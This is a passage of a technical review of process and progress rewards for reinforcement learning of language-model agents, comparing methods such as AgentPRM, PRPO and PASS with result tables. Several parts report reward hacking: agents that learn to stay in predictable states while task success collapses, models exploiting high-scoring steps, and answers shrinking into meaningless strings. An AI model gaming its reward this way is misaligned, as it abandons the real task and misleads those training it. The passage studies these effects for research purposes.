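AgentPRM also avoids sampling rollouts from the middle of a task. It uses temporal-difference learning, which builds the label for each action from the reward model's own predictions for later actions and from the final outcome. This helps with agents, because returning to an earlier state may be difficult or impossible. However, errors in the current predictions can enter the next set of labels.

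Xi and colleagues compared three reward models in beam search with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent. The tasks were online shopping (WebShop), following instructions in a grid world (BabyAI) and crafting objects in a text game (TextCraft). In the table, 8 × 8 means the search keeps eight candidates and tries eight actions from each.

| Task and beam | Outcome model | Value only | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
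| WebShop, 2 × 2 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 61.0 |
| WebShop, 8 × 8 | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI, 2 × 2 | 83.9 | 72.7 | 84.4 |
| BabyAI, 8 × 8 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft, 2 × 2 | 38.1 | 39.1 | 47.4 |
| TextCraft, 8 × 8 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

With the smaller 0.5-billion-parameter agent, the value-only model did better only on BabyAI with the 2 × 2 beam. The gains on WebShop and TextCraft are too large to dismiss, but the table doesn't establish that the progress term caused them. AgentPRM also introduces new labels, so the comparison isolates the effect of progress only if the value-only model was trained on the same labels. The comparison doesn't test separate provers, because all the values concern the agent's own chance of success.

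### An advantage from two versions of a model

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims that ordinary reinforcement learning already produces a progress score. The score compares the probability that the trained model gives an action with the probability that an earlier version, the reference model, gives it, and it is positive if training made the action more likely. Computing it requires neither rollouts nor a separately trained reward model.

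The claim comes from reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference. At each prefix, the best policy π* maximises

Σₐ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))]

where β sets the strength of the penalty, and Q is the expected future reward minus future penalties. The solution multiplies each reference probability by an exponential factor:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

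Here V(s) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the advantage of the optimal policy under the penalised objective, not that of the reference model or a freely chosen prover. The formula also holds when an environment responds unpredictably, because Q already averages over the possible responses. *CPL* (2024) made a similar derivation two years earlier, using the advantage of the optimal penalised policy to train on preferences between reasoning steps. Oh and colleagues add the application to existing agents without further training.

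This advantage differs slightly from the one used so far because V includes the penalty. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to choose an action with Q = 1 or one with Q = 0, and β = 0.5. The optimal policy then chooses them with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, and the formula gives them advantages of +0.28 and −0.72. These average +0.16 under the optimal policy, whereas an ordinary advantage would average zero. Both advantages rank the actions in the same order.

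The derivation also requires that training has found the optimal policy. After a single small update on the outcome reward under the idealised exponential rule, the log-ratio is proportional to the starting policy's advantage. For a partly trained model, the log-ratio could be a mixture that matches no single policy's advantage. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that near-optimality is hard to test for public models because developers rarely release the full training details.

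Some algorithms clip the ratio between new and old probabilities instead of using an explicit penalty. Oh and colleagues prove that keeping every ratio within 1 ± ε limits the KL divergence to about ε²/2. But the formula applies only to a policy that is optimal under a penalty, and staying close to the reference doesn't make a policy optimal. PPO and similar algorithms also clip relative to the policy before its latest updates, so many rounds of training can take it much further from the original reference.

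In the main test, each method chose one of eight attempts by an agent on four benchmarks. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Method of choosing | Gemma 4 4B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| WildReward-8B | 33.1 | 54.8 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Log-ratio | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Perfect choice | 45.4 | 67.5 |

The trained reward models were hardly better than chance here. ThinkPRM was trained on multi-step reasoning and WildReward on conversations with users, so the agent tasks were unfamiliar to both. Oh and colleagues report that the log-ratio also beat a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on one of the target tasks, which is a fairer test. Most of the average gain came from WebShop and an airline customer-service benchmark. On AgentDojo, which tests general tool use, ThinkPRM-14B did slightly better than the log-ratio with Gemma, at 44.3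 percent compared with 43.3.

Oh and colleagues also tested whether the score could separate successful attempts from failed ones. On airline tasks, the log-ratio did better than every trained reward model for all four agents. On retail tasks, it beat them for three of the four agents, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, did much better than the log-ratio for those three. The results also depended on how token scores were combined, and Oh and colleagues selected the best combination for each task. They report that a single fixed combination still beat the baselines.

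A smaller experiment tested the effect of choosing the wrong reference. It used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and selected among 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles by their log-ratio. With the true reference, this method selected a successful attempt every time. With a related base model as the reference, it improved on random choice by only 4.1 points.

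In FrozenLake, where an intended move succeeds only 80 percent of the time, even the true reference fell far short of perfect choice. Part of this gap is unavoidable when a score measures the quality of actions, because two attempts may contain equally good decisions and differ only in luck. In that case, we can't tell from their advantages which one succeeded.

None of these tests isolates the effect of rewarding progress rather than value, because the methods they compare also differ in many other ways. A model that scores its own attempts also has no separate prover. The test closest to having one used Gemma's log-ratio to score attempts by two Qwen agents. A successful airline attempt scored higher than a failed one about 75 percent of the time for one agent and 73 percent for the other. This is useful evidence that the score transfers between models, but only for evaluating finished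 attempts, not for training.

### What GRPO does to a step score

A progress score has already had a baseline subtracted, so the simplest way to use it with GRPO is to normalise only the outcome within the group and add progress afterwards:

credit = (R − group average of R) + αA

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* uses this formula, with progress measured under a best-of-4 prover. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) uses the same form with α = 1.2, but measures progress as the increase in the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after each segment. For search agents, *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) adds differences in a value potential to a normalised outcome score. In all three methods, the step term stays outside the group normalisation.

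Normalising the step scores as well can change what they reward. Suppose a problem has a starting success rate of 0.4, and every solution in the group fails after eight steps. Average progress is then −0.05 per step, so subtracting the average gives +0.05 to a restatement that makes no progress. With one-step credit, this shift acts as a baseline and has no effect on the average update. With summed credit, ten restatements add 0.5 to a solution's total, so the model again has a reason to write extra steps. If average progress is positive, the same subtraction penalises useful solutions for being long.

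GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation causes a different problem. Suppose the step rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05. If half the solutions in a group are correct, the outcome reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a typical step reward becomes about 0.1 when the two are normalised together. If all the solutions fail, only the step rewards vary, and the same division raises a typical step reward to 1. The step rewards therefore have ten times as much influence on problems where no correct solutions offset them.

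*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) demonstrated this effect in agents trained to predict their next observation. Each step's extra reward was the change in prediction accuracy, multiplied by a small weight. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, agents learned to stay in predictable situations. Prediction accuracy approached 100 percent while task success fell to almost zero.

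Reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 didn't help, because the standard deviation shrank with it and dividing by it restored the rewards' size. Removing only the division brought performance back to that of training without the extra reward. This is strong evidence about normalisation but weaker evidence about progress rewards, because accurate prediction is a different goal from success. If a method uses exact progress under a prover and adds it up over each solution, all failed solutions to a problem have the same total, so the division has no differences between them to enlarge. The risk returns if the algorithm normalises individual steps, as Wang's did, or if a verifier gives some failed solutions credit at the end.

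### PRPO and PASS

*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) normalises step scores on a fixed scale instead of within the group. A process reward model rates each segment from 0 to 1, and PRPO subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.289, the standard deviation of a uniform distribution on that range. It then adds the solution's outcome reward minus the group average. The ratings are absolute, so PRPO doesn't test progress rewards, but its ablations show how much the normalisation can matter.

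Suppose a sound segment has a rating of 0.90 in a group where the average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.02. Normalising within the group gives it −2.5, a severe penalty for a good segment, while the fixed scale gives it about +1.4. When Ding and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the group's own average and standard deviation, accuracy on MATH peaked at 64.0 percent, close to the 64.4 percent reached with the fixed scale, but suddenly fell to nearly zero from the sixth epoch (pass through the data).

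The choice of segments mattered even more. PRPO divides a solution where the model is most uncertain about its next token. Accuracy was 29.8 percent with segments of equal length and 2.4 percent with random boundaries, compared with 61.2 percent for ordinary GRPO. Ding and colleagues suggest that badly placed segments mix correct and incorrect reasoning, so one score reinforces or discourages both. They also found that training a 7-billion-parameter model on process scores alone shortened its answers until they became meaningless strings.

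The next comparison separates the benefit of having a process reward model from that of using its scores segment by segment. PRM-Avg adds the average process score to the outcome reward, so the whole solution receives one combined score. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes the same kind of method. PURE bases each step's credit on the lowest process reward from that step onward. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach because adding up step rewards encouraged models to exploit high-scoring steps.

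| Training method | Qwen 1.5B on MATH | Qwen 7B on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with outcome reward | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| PRM-Avg | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| PURE | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| PRPO | 64.4 | 72.0 |

PRPO beats outcome-only training by 3.2 and 2.2 points, but it beats PRM-Avg by only 0.4 and 1.0 points, or two and five problems on the 500-problem test set. The smaller model therefore got most of its gain over outcome-only training with PRM-Avg, which doesn't assign separate credit to segments.

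Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, propose a more general correction called PASS, with three parts:

- It normalises process, outcome and format rewards separately, so that one can't distort the scale of another.
- It groups neighbouring text with similar process scores into chunks and gives each chunk the same credit.
- It divides accumulated process credit by length, to counter incentives to write too much or stop too early.

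The separate normalisation prevents outcome rewards from masking the process signal in mixed groups. But if it includes division by the standard deviation, it still scales up small, possibly random differences in process scores until they count as much as large ones. Dividing by length also penalises longer solutions when the total score is positive and favours them when it is negative. Going from three steps to six lowers a total of +0.6 from 0.2 to 0.1 per step, but raises a total of −0.6 from −0.2 to −0.1 per step.

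PASS was more accurate than the GRPO baselines on mathematics and on questions that require several pieces of information. The process signals came from a trained process reward model in one case and a comparison with a teacher model in the other. The overall gain reflects all three changes together. The experiments test how to use a step signal, not whether progress is a better signal than value.

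*ExpRL* (2026) comes closer to isolating that choice. A language model judge scores each prefix by comparing it with a reference solution. The researchers turned the same scores into credits in three ways, using changes from step to step, comparisons with the final score, or normalisation across the group. All three gave broadly similar success rates over multiple attempts, so taking differences had no clear advantage over other ways of centring these scores. The result may not carry over to success probabilities, and the comparison didn't include raw value scores or a separate prover.

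### The case for outcome rewards alone

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 explained why the company had not used process reward models in its large-scale training. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also difficult. Automatic labels may be unreliable, while human labels are hard to collect at scale. Using a trained reward model also makes reward hacking more likely, and retraining it takes resources and complicates training. DeepSeek found such models useful for reranking answers and guiding search, but concluded that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning didn't justify the additional compute.

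Some of these objections apply less to progress rewards. Measuring progress by rollouts doesn't require anyone to judge whether a step is correct, and MRT's forced answers avoid the need for a trained reward model. But PRPO's segmentation results support DeepSeek's concern about defining steps. Using the process reward model also increased PRPO's time per training step from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds, which supports the concern about compute.

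Outcome-only training also assigns some credit to steps, even without a process reward model. Suppose four of eight solutions begin with the same line, three of those four are correct, and the other four solutions all fail. The average outcome is 0.75 for solutions with that line and 0.375 for the whole group, so GRPO reinforces the line. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO is equivalent to training with a process reward model based on such averages, and argues that this reduces the need for a separate process reward model.

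The estimates are good only where several solutions share a prefix. Once the solutions diverge, the estimate for each later step rests on a single outcome, and additional rollouts or a prover could help. The paper also points out that when some prefixes occur much more often than others in a group, GRPO's credits interfere with both exploration and exploitation. It proposes changing the weights in the loss, without adding process labels.

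DeepSeek's conclusion came from its own development work, not from a published test of progress against value. MRT and PRPO improved on outcome-only training in models of at most 8 billion parameters, using no more than about 20,000 training problems. Neither experiment was large enough to show whether those gains would hold in a run as large as R1's if the extra compute were spent on more outcome training instead.
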